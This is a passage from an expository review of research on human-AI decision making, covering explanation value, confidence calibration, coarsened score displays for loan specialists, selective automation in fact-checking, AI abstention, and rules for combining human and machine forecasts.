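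Whereas SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs, ILIV-SHAP divides up the prediction's value, meaning how much an ideal decision-maker who already had the person's answer would gain by also seeing the prediction. When people estimate a price, for example, floor area gets little credit if their own guesses already take full account of it, however much it changes the predicted price, while an input they tend to overlook gets more. The method needs a record of what people decide without help, along with the correct answers.

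To test it, Guo and colleagues asked 421 Americans to price 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on an unfamiliar scale. One model used all six facts, but the researchers added noise to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. Both models had average errors of just over 14%, but the six-fact model could add more to people's own estimates because it used the two facts they couldn't interpret.

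Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP scores, and some saw SHAP scores with the most useful inputs highlighted according to ILIV-SHAP. With the six-fact model, people's errors fell by these amounts from their first guess to their second:

| What people saw | Reduction in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 |
| With SHAP scores | 5.88 |
| With SHAP scores and ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 |

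Showing SHAP scores did no better than showing the prediction alone, and showing the highlights improved the result by about one point. With the four-fact model, however, people who saw the highlights reduced their errors by only 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three displays. They therefore seem to have done worse than people who saw no highlights.

The experiment doesn't show that the highlights help people choose which predictions to override. Participants had no private information in the usual sense, since the six-fact model used everything they could see, including two facts that meant nothing to them. They needed to know when to move towards the model's prediction, whereas a merchant who has just learned something from a supplier that the model lacks needs to know when to move away from it. The one-point gain could also have come from people giving the six-fact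 model more weight on every house. A better test would give people and the model different useful facts and measure whether the highlights led people to adjust the model's weight in the right cases.

### The most an explanation could add

Before testing an explanation, researchers can estimate whether it could improve decisions on the task at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman do this with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information provided.

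Suppose half of a hundred reviews are fake. Someone who gives the same answer every time gets 50 right. An ideal decision-maker who uses everything the text reveals gets 90, so the information in the reviews can add at most 40 correct answers. An ideal decision-maker who sees only the answers that people gave without an explanation gets 85. People have therefore already found most of what the reviews reveal, and an explanation could add at most five more correct answers. If an experiment finds a gain of two, that is 5% of the 40 but 40% of the five that an explanation could add.

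An explanation comes from the case and the system's prediction, so it adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who would already make perfect use of both. The upper limit on performance therefore depends on the task, not on the kind of explanation. Explanations help people only by pointing out what is hard for them to see, as a highlighted route does in a large maze. Separately calculating how much a particular explanation reveals by itself can help in choosing between designs.

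Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the method to two earlier sets of experiments. In the beer and book reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own answers already reflected, so the lack of improvement was predictable. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of about two.

People had more room to improve on the fake hotel reviews, because without help they were barely better than chance. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), and the two intervals overlap. The most likely reason is that any highlighting made people more willing to follow the AI, which was far more accurate than they were on this task. Without the random highlights for comparison, researchers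 would have credited the whole gain to the explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people check the answer. In their view, information that reveals little about a case can still help if it leads people to use their own knowledge better. For instance, a doctor who learns that a system is often unreliable may give more weight to what the patient said. Fok and Weld's table doesn't rule this out. It records whether people and AI together do better than either alone, and an explanation can improve decisions without achieving that.

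Private information raises the upper limit because the best possible decision would use facts that the system lacks. But an explanation drawn from the system's inputs cannot include what a supplier told a merchant. At most, it can show the merchant that the system did not use the supplier's news, and a list of inputs would show that more briefly.

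## Showing how sure the system is

People can use a system's confidence to judge how strong their own evidence must be before they should override it. Suppose a system is 95% confident in one of two answers and its confidence is calibrated, so answers given with that confidence are right 95% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person should override it only when their private information favours the other answer by more than 19 to 1. At 55% confidence, odds slightly above 1.2 to 1 are enough. Average accuracy can't be used this way because it is the same for every case.

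A system's confidence may hardly differ between its right and wrong answers. Even when the confidence is informative, people may misuse it.

### Calibration is not enough

A system that is right 80% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by giving 80% confidence in every answer. Someone who is right 70% of the time should then always follow it, and will get 80 answers in a hundred right. Suppose instead that a system with the same overall accuracy gives 98% confidence in half the cases and 62% in the other half, and that both figures are accurate. The same person, if equally good at both halves, should follow the system in the confident half (49 right) and use their own answers in the other half (35 right), for a total of 84.

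In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. Developers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by converting the scores, for example by turning every 90% into 80%. But this keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so sensitivity doesn't change. Improving sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training. Sensitivity varied widely among the language models Li and Steyvers compared, and it was not always higher in the more accurate models.

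They also derived how well a person could do with such a system. Let h be the person's chance of being right, the same in every case, and θ the system's accuracy. Let d be the gap between the system's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The best possible accuracy is

h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2, logit means log-odds and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The first part covers the cases where the system is less likely to be right than the person, who keeps their own answer. The second covers the right answers the person accepts from the system.

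In an experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots for three seconds and named the most common of four colours. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own. The last column of the table shows the formula's result using only each group's average accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People alone | People with the AI | Best possible by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
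| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Better confidence scores helped people choose which answers to override. If people had accepted answers at random from the AI that was right 66% of the time, their final accuracy would have been between their own accuracy and 66%, however often they accepted. The AI that was right only 55% of the time also helped people more than the three AIs that were more accurate but had lower sensitivity.

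These were favourable conditions, though. At a sensitivity of 0.99, the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Participants also learned the right answer after each of 100 rounds, which gave them plenty of practice in interpreting the scores, something people rarely get at work.

### When the person and the system both seem sure

A calibrated score can also conflict with what a person sees. Suppose an AI gives a 55% chance of drawing a red card from each of two piles, which is right on average because one pile is 65% red and the other 45%. A player then sees some cards from each pile, and by chance the 45% pile looks redder. A player who sensibly leans towards red after seeing more red cards may bet on the wrong colour for both piles.

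Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this problem can arise even when the AI's confidence is exactly the true probability given its inputs. The person's confidence also depends on other things, so the outcome can be less likely in cases where both the person and the AI are more confident of it. Someone who trusts high confidence more than low confidence then can't find the best decision rule. They propose calibrating the AI's scores separately for each level of the person's confidence, which requires knowing that level before showing the score.

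Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) turned the card example into an experiment with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess. In one group, the visible cards misled players by making piles look less red when they were redder than the AI's confidence suggested, and redder when they were less red. Players in two other groups saw cards that fitted better with the AI's confidence. When their first guess was the worse bet, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the misled group.

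That comparison changed the cards people saw, not the AI's confidence, so it doesn't show what a better display would achieve. A fourth group, which tests this more directly, saw the same misleading cards but with AI scores that the researchers had recalibrated using data from 302 other players. They ended up with the better bet only about 2 percentage points more often than players who saw the original scores. The recalibration removed only part of the mismatch, so a more thorough version might do better.

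### Replacing the score with a yes or no

If people misuse a detailed score, a company could show them less detail. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes telling them only whether the score is above or below a well-chosen threshold.

Suppose a loan officer should approve any loan with at least a 50% chance of repayment. One application gives the officer a poor impression of the borrower, so the officer would approve it only if the AI's score were above 75%. Dreyfuss and Hoong call scores between 50% and 75% a disagreement region, where a person who weighed the evidence correctly would decide differently from the officer. If the officer learns only that the score is above 50% and that borrowers with such scores repay 80% of the time, that rate exceeds the officer's 75% threshold. The officer therefore approves the loan, even if the hidden score is 60%.

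Coarsening can also do harm. A more pessimistic officer with a threshold of 85% would refuse every loan in the group, including one with a score of 95% that they would have approved if they had seen the score.

When the designer knows how the person reads each case, a tailored yes-or-no message always beats the full score for someone who misjudges the evidence. Designers seldom know this. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a good general choice is then the threshold someone would use if they had nothing but the AI's score. If a bad loan loses L and a good one earns G, it is

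L / (L + G).

This is 50% when the stakes are equal and 90% when a bad loan loses nine times what a good one earns. The rule gives roughly the best yes-or-no message, provided that a small change in the threshold would hardly affect who follows the message and that the people who follow it have much the same evidence as everyone else. Whether that message works better than the full score depends on how many decisions it corrects and how many it makes wrong.

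Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited about 150 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real applications from the lender Home Credit and earned ten cents for each correct decision. After a practice round, each judged ten applications under each of five conditions.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI's score was above 50% | 74% |
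| The full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Nothing | 68% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

The message at the 50% threshold beat the full score by 4 points and no AI by 6. Adjusting for differences between applications reduced its advantage over the full score to about 3 points, which was still significant. Messages at the other thresholds were no better than having no AI, so simplifying the score was not enough. Someone who learns only that a score is above 30% still doesn't know whether to approve the loan.

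The specialists had no useful private information, because the AI had everything on the application and more. Once the score was known, their own reading of the application didn't help predict who would repay. Following the AI every time would have given 82%, and every departure from it was more likely to hurt than help. The experiment therefore shows that coarsening got people to follow a better-informed system more often in the cases where they had been misusing its score. It doesn't test whether coarsening helps people recognise when the system is wrong.

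Specialists who thought they had relatively little private information gained 7.4 points from the 50% message compared with having no AI, and the others gained 4.2. When offered a choice at the end, 69 specialists wanted the full score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message and 35 wanted no AI. Many would have set the threshold above 50%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and they have not yet tried the method on people.

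### How well people do at each score

Loan specialists with the full score fell 12 points short of the AI alone. An average like this can hide cases where people do better than the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for such cases in the fact-checking experiment of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, last revised in August 2026.

Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. They define V(x) as the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right max(x, 1 − x) of the time, which is 80% when x is either 0.8 or 0.2. Both kinds of mistake count equally here, so

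V(x) − max(x, 1 − x)

is the average value, per case, of letting people override the AI at that score.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They earned a bonus for accuracy and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. To obtain x, the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true or false, compared the probabilities it gave to the two words, and corrected the result against known answers.

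People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But their estimated performance varied a good deal with the score:

| Score shown | People's accuracy | Accuracy from following the AI | Average value of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | −3 points |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | +7 points |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | −2 points |

Overriding the AI helped when its score was between about 33% and 69%, where it was unsure and people could find out more for themselves. Outside that range, people overrode it too much. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 100% than on one with a score of 50%.

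The curve also shows how much detail to give people. Suppose one statement scores 40% and another 60%. Showing those scores, instead of 50% for both, helps if the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is higher than V(0.5). This holds wherever the curve bends upwards, and the researchers found no evidence that it bent the other way. People should therefore see the full score in every case they decide.

This reasoning assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability implied by what they see. If so, one curve can predict the results of untried policies.

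### Letting the system decide some cases alone

The second stage tested five such policies on about 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy. Under the two selective automation policies, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see the score for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
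| AI decides confident cases, people don't see scores for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three average scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were close. The largest miss was for people without AI help, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be somewhat easier for people too. The assumption behind the predictions leaves this out.

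Selective automation produced almost all of the gain. When the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its scores for the rest added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People no longer decided the cases whose scores they misused most. The remaining scores were close to 50% and so contained little information. V(x) was also nearly flat in that range, so people did about as well without seeing the scores.

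The policy also saved time. People averaged about 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement with the full score. With selective automation, the average over all statements fell to 20 seconds when people saw scores and 16 when they didn't.

These two policies work by removing the option to override where people tend to use it badly, and they didn't make anyone better at choosing when to override. People still contributed, since the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal rule for combining people's reported judgements with the AI's would be only 75.3% accurate, so there was little left to gain.

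This option isn't available where the law requires a person to decide every case. In that situation, showing the score was clearly better than hiding it, by 3.5 points. Three categories worked as well as exact percentages, which suggests that a traffic-light display would lose very little.

### Overrating oneself

Agarwal and colleagues examined how much people overrode the AI's confident scores because of overconfidence rather than distrust of the AI. They used the judgements people made without scores to estimate how reliable people's own evidence was. They then compared how much people's judgements shifted in response to that evidence, and to the AI's score, with how much they should have shifted.

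Correcting people's excessive faith in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2. Correcting their response to the AI would have added 0.1. People took the AI's scores almost at face value, but 29% of the statements they called definitely false were in fact true. (This analysis was not part of the original plan, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.)

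The difference is easiest to see in odds. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI puts a statement at 80% and a person's own search, taken alone, puts it at 30%. If the two are independent, the right odds are 4 × 3/7, or a 63% chance that it is true. In a simple model, the participants behaved as if they raised the AI's odds to the power 0.8 and their own to the power 1.6. That gives

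4^0.8 × (3/7)^1.6 ≈ 0.78,

or 44%, so the person wrongly overrides the AI. Perfect weights would both be 1. For the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, the same model gives 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own evidence, which leads to 41% and the same mistake. The radiologists seem to have discounted the AI, while the fact-checkers exaggerated what they had found.

Based on two experiments, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. If this guess is right, clearer confidence displays would do little for people like the fact-checkers, who already believe the scores.

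### The same calculation with a better model

Given V(x), the researchers needed only a new model's scores to estimate how the best policy would change. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
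| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the last word on every statement made accuracy slightly higher than the AI's with GPT-4o, but would make it more than three points lower with Sol. Under the best policy, people would still have the last word on about one statement in seven, but this would add less than half a point to overall accuracy. They would do only slightly better than the AI on most of these statements, which lie near the edge of the range where people do better.

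Even that small gain may be an overestimate. It assumes that people would do as well on statements Sol is unsure about as they did on statements GPT-4o was unsure about without web access. Statements that Sol is still unsure about after a web search may be much harder for a person with a search engine. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so Sol is probably more accurate than the table suggests.

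Sol's confidence scores could be better. The probabilities of individual words are hard to get from models that reason before answering, so the researchers asked Sol to state a probability instead, and it often gave a round number. Asking GPT-4o to do the same cut its accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5%. Finer scores from Sol might change which cases should go to people.

### Why the full score worked for one group and not the other

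The loan specialists did better with less detail, while the best fact-checking policy showed people the full score for every case they decided. The most important difference between the two settings is probably private information. Fact-checkers could look things up, and their judgements without AI help were only weakly related to GPT-4o's scores. Someone who has found contrary evidence needs to know whether the AI's score is 55% or 95%, because the same evidence may justify an override at 55% but not at 95%. People can't tell these cases apart if they are told only that the score is above 50%.

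Loan specialists had nothing to weigh against the score, so helping them be accurate meant getting them to follow it. More detail only gave them more chances to depart from the score, and a firm yes or no made them depart less. The fact-checking data fit this explanation. When Agarwal and colleagues changed the goal from accuracy to getting people to follow the AI, a yes-or-no signal became the best display there too.

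Overlapping evidence may also have contributed. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that specialists read the same application the AI had already used, so they could count the same facts twice. In that situation, people's accuracy doesn't depend only on the average probability they see, and V(x) predicts less reliably how they would respond to a coarser signal.

The contrast is smaller than it first appears. When fact-checkers decided everything, exact scores were no better than three categories, and exact scores added almost nothing to selective automation. Grouping scores into categories may therefore be worth trying even where people have some private information, as long as one category is for cases where the AI is unsure. If automation had been allowed in the loan experiment, it would have got 82% of decisions right, compared with 74% for the best display.

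### Withholding advice

A system can also show that it is unsure by giving no advice. In the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, this leaves people free to use their own knowledge without fear of blame for defying a recommendation. It might also make them more attentive to the advice they do get.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility with 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions. About half the participants had an AI that always gave advice. The others learned that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

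| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highest (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-described experts became more willing to take advice. Everyone else became less willing, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own opinion, and that fewer recommendations give them a rest.

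The experiment is only weak evidence about whether people got better at choosing what to override. An exploratory analysis suggests that self-described experts accepted more of the advice that would improve their decisions, and so decided more accurately. But all the advice was sound, so participants never had to reject a wrong recommendation, and the AI withheld advice at random. Often a participant had already picked one good option and the AI recommended another, so switching gained nothing. The AI that always advised also made two extra recommendations of this kind during the first six decisions, which may have made confident people less willing to follow its advice. Withholding advice that was likely to be wrong would improve the advice people saw, but the effect on their judgement would need a separate test.

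### Warnings and highlighted words

Chatbots usually give an answer without a confidence score. Many carry a general warning that they can make mistakes, and some researchers have tried highlighting the parts of an answer that the model is least sure of. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested both the warning and the highlighting in an experiment with 400 people. It also tested advice that implied an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out. Participants answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test or estimated quantities from images, first alone and then again after seeing the model's advice in one of these forms.

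The aids made people follow wrong advice less often but generally did not make them better at choosing which advice to follow. Greater caution towards all advice, right or wrong, would produce this result. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

General warnings have done poorly elsewhere too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle false answers from language models and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who didn't see it. In another, attempts to make people more careful about sources increased their scepticism of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular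 false claims.

A warning that is the same for every answer doesn't help people judge which answers are more likely to be wrong, and neither does a system that always reports 80% confidence. Blanchard and colleagues find cues about where a system tends to fail more promising, although the evidence for these is limited. Highlighting uncertain words gives people different information for each answer, but a model's uncertainty about a word can reflect how to phrase a fact rather than whether it is true.

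Wording that reflects the model's confidence in the whole answer may work better. Li and Steyvers cite an experiment by Steyvers and others in which the wording of language models' explanations reflected the models' confidence. When that confidence was a good guide to accuracy, people were better at telling which answers were likely to be right.

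## Combining human and machine forecasts by rule

The loan specialists and fact-checkers had to decide for themselves how much weight to give the system's score relative to their own view. An organisation can take over that decision through aggregation, in which the person and the system each make a forecast and a formula combines them. People can then contribute what they know without having to judge how far it justifies departing from the system.

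The formula's result can be the final decision or advice to a person who may override it. Most of the evidence is about formulas whose result is final.

### The best weight for two forecasts

In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts so that the combination has the smallest possible error. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate their result. Let a be the system's forecast, h the person's and k the weight on the person, so that the combined forecast is

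(1 − k) × a + k × h.

Suppose again that neither forecast tends to be too high or too low, with typical errors σ(a) and σ(h), but let their errors now have a correlation ρ. The average squared error of the combination is then

(1 − k)²σ²(a) + k²σ²(h) + 2k(1 − k)ρσ(a)σ(h).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best weight on the person:

k = (σ²(a) − ρσ(a)σ(h)) / (σ²(a) + σ²(h) − 2ρσ(a)σ(h)).

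If a system is typically off by 10 units, a person is typically off by 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the person should get a weight of (100 − 30) / (100 + 225 − 60), or about 0.26, despite being the worse forecaster. The combined forecast is then typically off by 9.0 units, compared with 9.8 for a simple average and 10 for the system alone.

That weight depends heavily on the correlation:

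| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the person | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 9.8 | 11.9 |

At a correlation of two thirds, the person's forecast gets no weight because it is no more useful than the system's forecast with random noise added. Above two thirds, the weight is negative because the person tends to make the system's mistakes on a larger scale, perhaps by reacting more strongly to the same jump in last month's sales. So if the person's forecast is higher than the system's, the truth is probably lower than both. For example, if the correlation is 0.8, the system forecasts 200 and the person forecasts 220, the formula gives about 195.

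The weight k is also the share of a person's departures from the system's forecast that is justified, on average. If a person goes 20 units above the system and the outcome is typically 5 units above it, k is 0.25. The earlier test of whether changing a forecast reduces its error is equivalent to testing whether k is more than one half. When k is between zero and one half, the person's full changes fail that test, but a formula can still improve the forecast by applying only part of each change.

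For the merchants who profitably changed demand forecasts at a spare-parts chain, the reported variances imply a k of about 0.87, well above one half. The best single weight would therefore have kept most of each change. It would have reduced squared error by only about 2% more than the merchants' own changes did.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

In practice, an organisation must estimate the errors and their correlation from past cases. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than 50 years of research and report that simple averages often beat weights that should in theory be better. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest, a simple average of several methods came third on yearly data.

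*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) offers one explanation, that the best weights often improve on equal weights by so little that errors in estimating them cancel the gain. In the example with typical errors of 10 and 15, an estimated weight should beat a simple average after about eight past cases (assuming normally distributed errors and conditions that don't change). If the person's typical error were 12, the best weight would be 0.39, and using it instead of a simple average would reduce the typical error only from 8.5 to 8.4. An estimated weight would then need about 30 past cases to beat a simple average, and few merchants have that many comparable forecasts for a new kind of product.

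Negative weights are especially unreliable. Radchenko and colleagues show that they arise when two forecasts have similar accuracy and highly correlated errors, which is also when small mistakes in estimating the correlation matter most. If the machine's typical error is 10 and the person's is 11, the person's weight is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.85 and −0.38 at a correlation of 0.95. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues did better on a survey of professional economic forecasters by choosing the cutoff from the data, which improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

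*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes adding a fraction of the combined forecast's latest error to the next forecast. For example, if last month's forecast was 10 units too low, this month's might be raised by 3. With this correction, combinations that used estimated weights were often more accurate than simple averages again.

A simple average can also be less accurate than the system alone. In the main example, averaging improves on the system only if the correlation between the person's errors and the system's is below 0.25. If the person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the system's, averaging makes the forecast worse even when their errors are uncorrelated.

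For decisions that have no number to average, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes asking a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The final answer is then right 86% of the time, and 35% of cases need a second person. Much of that gain disappears if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

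### Information that both sides share

Forecasts often have correlated errors because they rely on the same facts. Wang and colleagues point out that combining forecasts based on largely the same information is unlikely to improve accuracy much. It can also give the shared facts too much weight.

Suppose a large group of buyers forecast sales of a new product. They have all read the same market report, which suggests 200. Each has also talked to a few customers, and across the group those conversations suggest 240 on average. Each buyer gives the report and their own conversations equal weight, which is reasonable for someone who has heard from only a few customers, so their forecasts average 220. But the errors in the conversations largely cancel out across the group, while any error in the report remains in every forecast, so the best estimate is close to 240.

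Someone who sees only the forecasts can't tell how much of the 220 comes from the report. Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed also asking each person to predict the average of the others' forecasts. Each buyer knows that the others have read the report, and expects their conversations to point to roughly the buyer's own forecast. The buyers' guesses therefore average 210, halfway between the report's 200 and the average forecast of 220. Since the guesses are lower than the forecasts, the report is probably pulling the forecasts down.

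Palley and Soll's simplest formula adds the 10-unit gap to the average forecast once, for an estimate of 230. The neutral pivoting formula described earlier adds it twice, for 240. In this model, the right correction is the gap divided by the weight that people give their private information. Adding the gap twice is therefore right if that weight is one half, but overcorrects if it is higher.

A company could try something similar with one person and one system by asking the person to guess the system's forecast before seeing it. Someone who forecasts 271 and expects the system to forecast 211 believes they have information the system lacks, and that it adds 60 units to the forecast. If the system actually forecasts 260, it may already account for most of that information. A rule could then give the person's forecast less weight, though the company would need past cases to estimate how much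 less.

### Learning from past judgements

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a study by Blattberg and Hoch of forecasts by managers and statistical models at five companies. The managers and models were about equally accurate, and combining their forecasts improved accuracy. On average, the managers' forecasts explained 25% of the variation that the models left unexplained. Using all of that information would reduce a model's typical error by about 13%.

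Gains like this depend on what people can add. In the fact-checking experiment, for example, even an ideal formula for combining people's answers with the AI's would have done little better than selective automation.

More elaborate rules treat different kinds of judgement differently. In integrative judgement learning, developed by Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, a planner adjusts the system's forecast. An algorithm that has learned the usual biases in such adjustments then corrects the result, much like the debiasing of demand planners' forecasts. Van Hove (2024) reports in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* that this method beat ordinary adjustment and other ways of combining forecasts in the laboratory and in most field tests. Van Hove works for a company that sells decision software, but did not develop the method.

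*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) describes a method meant to save planners' time by asking them only for the judgments they make well. In two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of a cut, but poor at choosing the size of an increase. The resulting method involved planners as little as possible and was about as accurate as more traditional ones. In an online experiment, it reduced the time people spent on planning by 38%.

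A merchant who says only "higher" can still pass on what a supplier said about early demand, and the rule can estimate the size of the increase if there are enough comparable past cases.

### Cases that the system can't tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah's *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, mentioned earlier for its way of detecting private information, proposes a rule for using people's judgement only where it adds something to the system's.

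The designer starts with a set of models that an organisation could realistically use, and sorts cases into groups within which none of those models can predict the outcome. Formally, let Y be the outcome, between 0 and 1, and f(X) a model's prediction from the recorded facts X. A group qualifies if

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

for every model f in the set, where α is a small tolerance. The models may be very good at telling one group from another, but they give almost no help in telling cases apart within a group.

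The rule then uses past cases to fit a separate straight line in each group, predicting the outcome as γ + β × H, where H is the expert's judgement. If that judgement doesn't predict the outcome in a group, β is zero and the rule ignores the expert there. Alur and colleagues proved that, within each group, the rule's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the set by at least

4Cov(Y, H)² − 2α.

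An expert who is less accurate than the models overall can therefore still improve the predictions in some groups.

They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. They took the majority view of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared the algorithms with three other radiologists. Across all the X-rays, the algorithms and these three radiologists performed about equally well.

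But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung, so none of them could separate the real cases from the false alarms. The radiologists could do so to some extent. The table shows their results on these X-rays, calculated from the published rates.

| | False alarms caught, out of 42 | Real cases missed, out of 106 | Change in correct answers | Real cases among those the radiologist called clear |
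|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 18 | 17 | +1 | 49% |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 | −9 | 59% |
| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 | +1 | 47% |

Alur and colleagues conclude that all three radiologists beat every algorithm on these X-rays. They measure performance by correlation with the correct answer, which is zero for an algorithm that always gives the same answer. But letting the first or third radiologist override the algorithms would have added only one correct answer in 148 cases, and letting the second do so would have lost nine. If missing a collapsed lung is worse than raising a false alarm, letting any of the three override the algorithms would probably have done harm.

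The radiologists' judgements were still useful as evidence. About 72% of these patients had a collapsed lung. The share was 49% among those the first radiologist called clear and 79% among the rest. A rule that predicts these two percentages has about 8% less squared error than one that predicts 72% for everyone. This comparison fits and tests the rule on the same patients, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The rule can lower the estimated risk when a radiologist sees nothing wrong, without treating the patient as healthy.

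The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they might have added more with the patient's history. But the answers counted as correct came from other radiologists, who may share some of their habits, which would make the radiologists being tested look better than they are.

In a second test, people judged from photographs whether groups had escaped from a puzzle room. An algorithm using facts extracted from the photographs was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of judges. Among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, the judges' answers still helped predict who had escaped, so the judges seem to have noticed something that the extracted facts left out.

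### Do people and bots forecast better together?

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving the right outcome 50.1% instead of 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which is like 61% instead of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI models similarly catching up with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

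Each team's forecast already combines its members' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses the median. Adding members did not always help. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, although the ten best bots had almost matched them. In the spring contest, bot teams did worse as they grew beyond about ten members.

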